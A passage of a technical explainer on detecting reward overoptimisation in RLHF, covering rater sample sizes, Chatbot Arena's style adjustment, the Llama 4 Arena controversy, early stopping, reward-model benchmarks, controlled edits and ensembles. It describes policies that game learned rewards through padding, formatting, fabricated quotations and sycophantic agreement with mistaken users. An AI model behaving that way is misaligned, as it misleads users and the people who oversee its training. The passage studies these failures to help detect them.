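| 1 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 8,820 | 2,940 |
| 5 | 12,740 | 2,548 |

The team needs at least 1,960 prompts, however many raters judge each pair. Extra ratings per pair help measure disagreement between raters, but if the aim is to detect a decline and prompts are plentiful, the money is better spent on getting one rating each for more prompts.

Ratings from the same person are also correlated. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between a rater's choices is only 0.02, the required sample almost doubles, to about 9,700. Duplicate prompts also produce correlated ratings, and Arena discards about 10% of its votes to limit the influence of very common prompts.

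**Rater disagreement.** Inconsistent ratings move the observed win rate towards 50%. The study of personalised answers found a 68% repeat rate. If random slips caused all the changes, each rating would differ from the person's settled view 20% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A true win rate of 48% would then appear as 48.8%, and detecting the difference from 50% would take about 13,600 comparisons instead of 4,900.

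Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. A win rate of 48% could come from two equally sized groups, one preferring the new policy 60% of the time and the other 36%. The overall figure would then hide a large loss for the second group, so a team needs an adequate sample from each group to detect such losses.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A rising observed win rate can also mislead if raters are responding to longer answers and more headings. One way to examine this is to add those differences to the Bradley–Terry regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this adjustment on the public leaderboard in August 2024. In simplified form, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

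$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \cdots\big),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, each $z$ is a difference in style and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together. Li and colleagues used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

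They divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Suppose the current checkpoint beats an earlier one 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. Its answers typically run to 300 tokens and the earlier one's to 200, so $z = 0.2$. If $\gamma$ for length is 2.5, length contributes 0.50 to the log-odds. The remaining difference in strength is −0.09, which gives a style-adjusted win rate of about 48%, the estimated rate if the answers were equally long.

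The regression can estimate $\gamma$ only if the difference in length varies from pair to pair. If the current checkpoint's answers are always 50% longer, no amount of data can separate the effect of length from the effect of the checkpoint.

After the adjustment, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

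Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational. An answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality along with the padding. The adjusted win rate is best read alongside the raw one. If the two differ greatly, length or formatting predicts much of the improvement, but people still have to judge whether the extra text is useful.

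The adjustment partly corrects for rater error, but only for features that someone has thought to include. In the savings example, it would reduce the credit answer A gets for its heading and table. But it would reduce the credit for a correct answer with the same layout by the same amount, so it can't reveal that A's sum is wrong.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and publicised a Chatbot Arena result for it. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an "experimental chat version" earned the result, ranking second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers they had seen in the Arena.

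LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to test the public version and announced changes to its rules. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and the rules at the time did not expressly forbid customised versions (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

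The experimental model dropped from second place to fifth with the style adjustment on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The public version ranked much lower, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The often-repeated figure of 32nd place comes from a user's post on X.

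The public and experimental versions were different models, so the public version's rank doesn't show how the experimental one would have done without its style. The original style adjustment covered length and formatting but not tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emoji and sentiment, which were prominent in the experimental model's answers. The votes show that people liked the experimental version, but not whether they would have liked it as much after checking its answers.

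In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised a broader practice in which companies test private variants and publish selected results. As in the example of ten equal checkpoints, selecting the best score exaggerates quality even if nobody tunes a model to the voters. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024.

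Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still lets companies test several variants privately. If a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For models that get an early public release on the site, the company must confirm in writing that the tested and final versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Every model needs at least 1,000 votes.

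Arena's text leaderboard applied the style adjustment by default in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. For models that search the web, however, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. A training team should therefore estimate style effects on its own prompts instead of borrowing them from a public leaderboard.

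### Stopping a run when outside scores fall

A team that measures quality during training also needs a rule for acting on the results. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for platforms that run many training jobs at once. If a job's score falls from one evaluation to the next twice in a row, the system stops the job and keeps the best checkpoint. The score can come from a benchmark or from win rates on held-out comparisons, but not from the learned reward.

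In the main experiment, the rule caught 99.3% of the runs that had begun to overoptimise and wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. An alternative rule that stopped a run when its training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7% of healthy runs, because the loss levelled off at similar points in both kinds of run.

Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these runs by generating the training curves from formulas, and did not test the rule on records of real training. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the healthy runs, it kept rising to the end, apart from noise.

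The second assumption may make the 1.5% figure too optimistic in practice. Suppose a real run levels off and its later scores differ only by independent noise. Any three consecutive scores then have a one-in-six chance of falling twice, and over six evaluations the rule has about a 52% chance of stopping the run. Stopping such a run may do little harm, since the best checkpoint is kept, but the team could not treat the alarm as good evidence of overoptimisation.

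Noise weakened the rule in the simulation too. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise was 0.05, the rule stopped 7.2% of healthy runs and caught 88.9% of faulty ones. At 0.12, those figures were 14.0% and 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues expect two declines to be too weak a criterion once the noise is about as large as the drop. By that standard, the rule needs several thousand ratings per evaluation to be useful for detecting a two-point fall in a human win rate.

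Waiting for more declines before stopping doesn't necessarily help. The simulated RLHF runs were evaluated after every 15% of training, which left time for only two or three evaluations after most peaks, so a rule that required four declines stopped almost no runs. More frequent evaluations allow earlier stopping, but with human raters each one adds the full cost of a new sample.

### Errors that the raters share

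Fresh comparisons provide up-to-date human judgements, but ratings from the same kind of rater repeat the same errors. In the savings example, a checkpoint that switched from the correct answer to the wrong answer with the table would have an observed win rate of 70% among the hurried raters, but 5% among people able to check the sum.

A larger sample makes the misleading result look more certain. With 784 ratings, the 95% margin of error around 70% is about 3.2 points, and with 4,900 it is about 1.3. If the reward model also predicts 70%, the gap between the predicted and measured figures is zero, and the plot shows no problem throughout the run.

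In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that the site's crowd votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements, which is good evidence that voters do not choose at random. But experts can share the crowd's mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A policy that writes fluent, detailed but incorrect answers could therefore win blind comparisons even when the raters are well qualified.

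## Testing the reward model with held-out data, benchmarks and controlled edits

Fresh human comparisons test the policy, and every new checkpoint needs new ratings. A team can also test the reward model separately, by checking its choices on comparisons with known answers or by changing a response in a controlled way and seeing how the score changes. The team can do this before reinforcement learning starts, with little effort and usually without new raters. Most of these tests are designed to detect reward-model error. When the right answer doesn't depend on opinion, as in arithmetic, they can also reveal rater error that the reward model has learned.

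### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually set aside some of the human comparisons when they fit a reward model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The ceiling is below 100% because raters are inconsistent. If 20% of recorded choices differ from the rater's settled view, a reward model that always picked the settled view would score 80%.

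Held-out accuracy can't reveal drift during a run. Reinforcement learning changes the policy but not the reward model or the held-out pairs, so accuracy is the same at step 1,000 as at step 0. The pairs typically come from older models, while Wang and colleagues describe optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the source of the pairs matters. They took an existing reward model as the gold reward and used its scores to relabel UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then trained five reward models, each on a different mixture of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the 2.8-billion-parameter policy they were about to train. For comparison, they made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses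 very similar scores.

| Training pairs from the policy itself | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback responses had the highest accuracy on similar pairs (76.2%) and the lowest on the policy's own responses. A developer who saw only the first result would have chosen it. The 17.5-point gap existed before reinforcement learning had changed the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

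### Low error and high regret

Even accuracy on the policy's own responses can mislead if the team measures it before training, because a response that is rare at the start can become common later. The invented example below has three possible answers to the savings question. One is correct, one is wrong, and one is wrong and also includes a fabricated quotation from a bank. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but gives the third the highest score. The last two columns use the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

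| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Share before training | Share at $\beta = 1$ | Share at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 2.7% |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 39.9% | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong, with fabricated quotation | −1 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 97.3% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.95 |

The reward model correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy. A test set of 1,000 such pairs would contain about four with the fabricated quotation, and a reviewer could easily dismiss those errors as noise. Light optimisation improves the policy, but heavy optimisation makes it give the worst answer nearly every time, while the average learned reward rises from 0.60 to 1.97.

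The best policy here would always give the correct answer and earn a true reward of 1. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls below this, so the heavily optimised policy has a regret of 1.95 out of a possible 2. Fluri and colleagues (2024) showed more generally, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that a low error on the data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

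Higher accuracy on the same kind of data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the policy initially gave the fabricated quotation in one response in a million, the error rate would be about a thousand times smaller, but with $\beta = 0.05$ the policy would still end up giving that answer more than 99% of the time. The data need to cover the responses that optimisation will make common. This result shows that accuracy can mislead, but experiments are needed to show how often it does in practice.

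### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public set of response pairs, and the fraction of the achievable gain in gold reward obtained by a policy trained on the proxy.

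The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The relationship also varied by subject, and on maths prompts the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n and only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on more responses per prompt, which improved predictions of policy quality even with the same annotation budget.

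One of their findings seems to contradict Razin's. Drawing the test responses from the model they were about to optimise did not consistently help. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. The results probably differ because the two groups created their imperfect reward models in different ways. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model worse almost everywhere, so any reasonable test set will reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues instead varied the kind of responses in the training data, which makes a reward model good in one region and bad in another. A team with old comparisons and a new policy faces this uneven accuracy.

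The construction of the test pairs can matter even more than their source. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs on maths problems, using 14 publicly available reward models. They first measured how badly each reward model led to overoptimisation when selecting among up to 1,024 responses. With $f$ as the fitted curve for true quality and $g$ as the curve for the learned reward, their measure is

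$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A reward model that tracked quality perfectly would have $\gamma = 0$. If the gold reward is $x(1 - 0.2x)$ and the learned reward is $1.25x$, $\gamma$ is 0.88 when measured up to the peak at $x = 2.5$ and 1.16 when measured up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Computing $\gamma$ required more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so the group looked for a small benchmark that would predict it. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each benchmark design explained for one of their two policies. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct.

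| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.032 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.179 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.214 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.915 |
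| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.936 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench's maths section, which predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while machine-written solutions averaged 407. A reward model could therefore tell the two apart without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues recommend making correct and wrong answers as alike as possible except in correctness, and comparing several correct answers with several wrong ones, drawn from many different models.

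They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict $\gamma$. One design whose correlation with $\gamma$ was near 0.9 explained 0.74 of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 0.83. This comparison is weak evidence, because with 14 reward models the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.91. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are probably far too large to be due to chance. However, results from maths may not carry over to prompts without a right answer.

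In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward model benchmark scores predict human votes. They trained language models against different reward models and put the results on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language models after training, so choosing between them by that score would have been counterproductive.

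Their own benchmark includes a test that a team can easily copy. They collected 32 responses per prompt to questions with checkable answers, used the reward model to select the highest-scoring response from the first one, two, four and so on, and plotted how often the selected response was correct. With a good reward model, the curve rises with the number of candidates. On programming problems, many of the curves rose and then fell, so the test can detect overoptimisation without any raters or training. However, selecting from 32 candidates is only mild optimisation, so a curve that is still rising at that point may fall under stronger optimisation.

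*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the original benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models that led the old benchmark scored about 20 points lower on the new one. The best model in the published table averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

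A category called Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the margin between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. The spread matters because training can amplify an arbitrary preference between right answers. If "red" scores half a point above "green", training a policy to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its odds of saying "red" over "green" by about 150.

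Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results and were a useful signal for PPO. But policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different model family from the policy, so the highest-scoring reward model wasn't always the right choice. In the factuality category, two language models decided which responses were accurate, so an error that both missed would count as a correct answer.

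### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Part of the dependence on the policy comes from how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives two responses with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the reward model scores them $r_1$ and $r_2$. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the first response in proportion to $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$. If each response has a probability of 50%, this expression equals 0.25 for scores of 1 and 0. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the responses identically, but the expression equals 0.005, so the push is 50 times weaker.

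A reward model may spread its scores widely over responses that the policy never gives but barely separate the ones it does give. Multiplying all the scores can't always fix this. Razin and colleagues therefore measure reward variance on the policy's own responses, after putting all reward models on a common scale. They prove that when this variance is low, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Different starting policies give different responses, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

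In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one with perfect rankings and compressed scores. The researchers note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress. For best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

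Slow learning is a visible problem rather than a silent failure, since the learned reward also stays flat. High reward variance with low accuracy is more dangerous. Of four public reward models tested on several policies, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in learned reward, without a corresponding increase in gold reward. A team that chose its reward model by how quickly the learned reward rose during training would have picked that one.

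### Controlled edits

A benchmark score counts a reward model's mistakes but doesn't identify their cause. Controlled edits can, because they change one thing at a time:

1. Take a few hundred prompts whose answers someone can check, and a correct response to each.
2. Change one feature of style and leave the content alone. Make the response longer, add headings or a table, or make the wording more confident.
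3. Separately, damage the content and leave the style alone. Change a figure, reverse a conclusion or remove a necessary warning.
4. Have a person or a program confirm that the first set of edits preserved the content and the second set damaged it.
5. Score every version and average the change in score for each type of edit.

In the savings example, the reward model gave 2.0 to answer A, which had a table and a wrong sum, and 0.5 to answer B, which was plain and correct. Hypothetical scores for edited versions of B could explain the 1.5-point difference.

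| Edit to answer B | Content | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a heading and a year-by-year table | Still correct | +1.4 |
| Make the wording more confident | Still correct | +0.5 |
| Replace 16,289 dollars with 15,000 | Now wrong | −0.4 |

The reward model lowers the score for the wrong sum, but it raises the score for a table by more than three times as much. Some reward for a table is reasonable, but here it outweighs a serious mistake. The three changes happen to add up to 1.5, but the effects of real edits may depend on each other, so a team should score the combinations too.

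To test whether the reward model favours agreement with the user, the team can edit the prompt rather than the response, because making a response agree usually changes its content. For example, the team can add a sentence in which the user says they expect the wrong answer, 15,000 dollars. It should then compare the gap between the correct and wrong answers' scores under each prompt, not one response's score across the two prompts, since Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If the correct answer scores 0.2 points above the wrong one under the neutral prompt and 0.8 points below it under the edited prompt, the user's opinion has shifted the comparison by one point towards agreement.

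Small changes in wording or format can greatly affect how a reward model ranks responses. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed inputs, and in one example, changing a few words without changing the meaning flips which response the model prefers. Changing only the format of answers to maths problems cut ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. To reduce this sensitivity, the researchers trained reward models to give similar scores to an original and its paraphrase. This also made the models more robust to kinds of edit not used in training, and it led to better outputs when the researchers used the models for alignment.

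Edits that damage content test for the opposite fault, where the score barely changes when it should drop. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. A reward model that ignored headings and length would pass every test based on style edits but could still fail to distinguish the two proofs.

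Shihab and colleagues' *Evaluator Stress Tests* uses this contrast between sensitivity to style and sensitivity to content to detect gaming of an evaluator. The same idea can track a policy during training. A team rewrites responses from an earlier and a current checkpoint in one plain style, keeping their content, and scores them again. Suppose the learned reward rose from 1.2 to 2.0 between the checkpoints, but the rewritten responses score 0.8 and 0.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.8-point gain remains when the style is the same. The other 0.7 points came from presentation, and a person should judge whether users benefit from it.

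When a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature, such as length, it may also change the tone or drop a qualification. The change in score then reflects all of these edits together. Evaluators can estimate the effect of rewriting alone by also scoring a rewrite of the original that leaves out the intended change.

### Length as a driver of reward

Length has been the standard example of a style shortcut since *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the increase in learned reward in RLHF. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced much of RLHF's apparent improvement.

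A team can check its own run by grouping responses by length. In the invented figures below, the learned reward rises from 0.70 to 1.30.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, under 200 tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average reward, 200 tokens or more | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Share with 200 tokens or more | 30% | 80% |
| Average reward, all responses | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the reward rose by only 0.1. If each group's share of responses had stayed the same, the average would have reached 0.80, so the remaining 0.5 points came from the policy writing long responses more often. Some of those responses may need the extra length, and the grouped averages don't show whether it is padding or a fuller explanation. Padding edits are a useful second test because they add length without information.

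Later benchmarks show that preferring longer responses can be worse than guessing. A baseline from Frick and colleagues that judged responses by verbosity alone picked the correct one 46% of the time across five kinds of problem, and 31% of the time in programming. Rafailov's experiments showed that correcting for length is not enough, however. Kim's group found that even test pairs without the large length gap predicted overoptimisation poorly when the wrong answers were all restyled copies of one response.

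### Looking for the cause in the comparison data

When an edit shows that a reward model favours tables, the preference may have come from the raters or arisen during training. To help separate these causes, a team can fit a regression like Arena's style adjustment to the comparison data and estimate how much each feature adds to the log-odds that a rater chooses a response.

Score differences in a Bradley–Terry reward model are measured in log-odds, like the regression coefficients, so the team can compare the two directly. Suppose that, in the regression, adding a table to a response raises the log-odds that a rater chooses it by 0.6, while adding a table raises the learned reward by 1.4. The extra 0.8 is reward-model error. Whether the other 0.6 is rater error depends on whether better-informed people would value the table as much. The comparison is approximate because, as with the style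 adjustment, the regression is observational.

An ordinary regression needs a list of features, and people tend to list the ones they already suspect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) instead extracts interpretable features from the comparison data and finds which of them predict raters' choices. A developer can review these predictive features before training and decide which preferences the policy should learn. Controlled edits can then test whether the reward model has picked up any that look undesirable.

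A preference that looks minor in the data may not stay minor. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how optimisation can strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of truth. The optimal-policy formula shows how this can happen. Let $A$ be 1 when a response agrees with a mistaken user and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the reference model's rate of agreement, and let $t = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation. At the start,

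$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[A] = \mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}}\big),$$

where each $\bar r$ is the average learned reward for that kind of response. Agreement initially grows if agreeing responses score higher on average, and it shrinks if they score lower.

Suppose the reference model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.4 points higher than every disagreeing one. The optimal policy then agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, a team can sample responses to prompts that contain a user's mistake and compare the average scores of those that agree and those that disagree. The test needs no raters, though someone must know that the user is mistaken. It also doesn't show why agreement scores well, and the reason may simply be that people like it.

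### Biases that nobody listed

Controlled edits test only the features that someone has thought to change. Gao's proxy model, for example, scored a description of a tornado far above the right answer to the riddle about holes and water. A team that checked for length, headings, confidence and agreement could have found no problems and missed this error. Similarly, features extracted from the comparison data cover only what varied in that data, but a policy under heavy optimisation may find high-scoring responses that the data never contained.

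Researchers can extend the list of edits by sampling many responses from the current policy and reading the highest-scoring ones for shared features. Each suspected feature can then be tested with a new edit. It is important to repeat this during training because the most rewarded features may change as the policy does. Some shared features will be too subtle for a reader to notice, but detectors that use the model's internal activations may find a few of them.

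The person who writes the edits can also be wrong. An editor who believed that 5% interest for ten years adds 50% to 10,000 dollars would mark 15,000 dollars as the correct answer and 16,289 as the damaged one. The reward model would then pass the test by preferring the wrong answer. This mistake is easy to catch by checking the arithmetic, but on questions where the editor shares the raters' misconceptions, controlled edits will miss the same errors the raters missed.

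## Disagreement between independent scorers

A team can look for errors by scoring the policy's responses with several models and checking whether the scores diverge over time. Unlike controlled edits, this does not require guessing which features a reward model favours. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons should agree about responses like those in the data, but they have to extrapolate on unfamiliar responses and may do so differently. Growing disagreement therefore suggests that the policy has moved to responses that the comparisons provide little information about. The extra scorers can be other reward models or a language model that played no part in the training.

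### Measuring the spread

With an ensemble, meaning several reward models used together, the test has four steps:

1. Train about five reward models on the same comparisons, changing the random seed each time.
2. Choose a fixed set of prompts and score the reference model's responses with every reward model.
3. At each checkpoint, score the policy's responses to the same prompts. For each reward model, subtract the score it gave the reference response.
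4. Compute the variance of these gains across the reward models, average it over prompts, and plot it against training steps.

Only score differences within a prompt are meaningful, so without the subtraction, two reward models could agree on every comparison and still give scores ten points apart.

Most research on ensembles has used them to change the training reward instead of raising an alarm. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one:

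$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last sum is the variance between the reward models, which serves as the alarm. A team can track this variance whichever rule it uses for training. The invented scores below show how the rules differ on two answers to the savings question, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

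| Answer | Five scores | Variance | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with fabricated quotation | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, −0.2 | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 1.19 |
| Correct | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 0.004 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Four of the five reward models score the fabricated quotation too highly. As a result, taking the mean ranks the wrong answer higher, while the other two rules for combining scores rank the correct answer higher.

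*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules approximate a single formula, $-\beta \log\big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\big)$. It approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times the variance. This normal approximation can be badly wrong when one scorer differs greatly from the rest. For the fabricated quotation at $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives −0.04, but the approximation gives −2.5, far below any of the five scores.

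Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, so a large spread on one response means little. Averaging over 1,000 responses would reduce the error to about 2% if the responses were independent.

### Does the spread grow when quality falls?

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's gold-reward experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and most ensembles contained five reward models of 44 million parameters each. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between raters.

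Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case and penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, while the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was roughly 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels and 75% higher on noisy ones. Under PPO, the worst-case and penalised rules still needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

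When the policy trained on the scorers' mean during PPO, the variance between scorers almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. It also started much higher with noisy labels, so a team using variance to detect failure should compare it with its starting value rather than a fixed threshold.

When policies were trained on the penalised reward with noisy labels, the variance between scorers grew by only about 20%, and these policies scored higher on the gold reward. However, a policy trained to avoid disagreement will show little of it whether or not its responses are good, so a team that includes the variance in the training reward needs a different scorer to detect failure.

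### Why different pretraining helps

The reward models in each of Coste's ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Two of the tasks used human comparisons.

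Held-out accuracy barely differed among the 25 reward models. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used one reward model to select the best of 64 summaries and scored its selections with the others.

| Scorer | Average score before selection | Average score of the selected summaries |
|---|---|---|
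| The reward model that made the selection | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Others with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Others with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 |

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Reward models with different pretraining share fewer of these mistakes, and they gave the selected summaries noticeably lower scores. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most when the KL penalty was weak.

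Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also produced better policies. Best-of-64 summaries chosen by these ensembles' average score beat the supervised model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so these win rates may be too high.

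However, the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. On the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for factual errors.

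The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when the choice between two responses is close, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their conclusion is less optimistic than Coste's, probably in part because they used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels.

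### The error that disagreement cannot show

A short calculation shows how much a shared error can hide. Suppose each of $k$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and an individual part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Comparing the scorers with one another cancels the shared part. Averaging their scores leaves the shared part intact and divides the variance of the individual part by $k$. Therefore

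$$\text{visible spread} = \sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{error variance of the mean} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

The first formula applies when the variance between scorers uses a divisor of $k-1$. Coste's divisor of $k$ makes the spread slightly smaller. The next table sets $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Visible spread | Error variance of the mean, 5 scorers | Error variance of the mean, 50 scorers |
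|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

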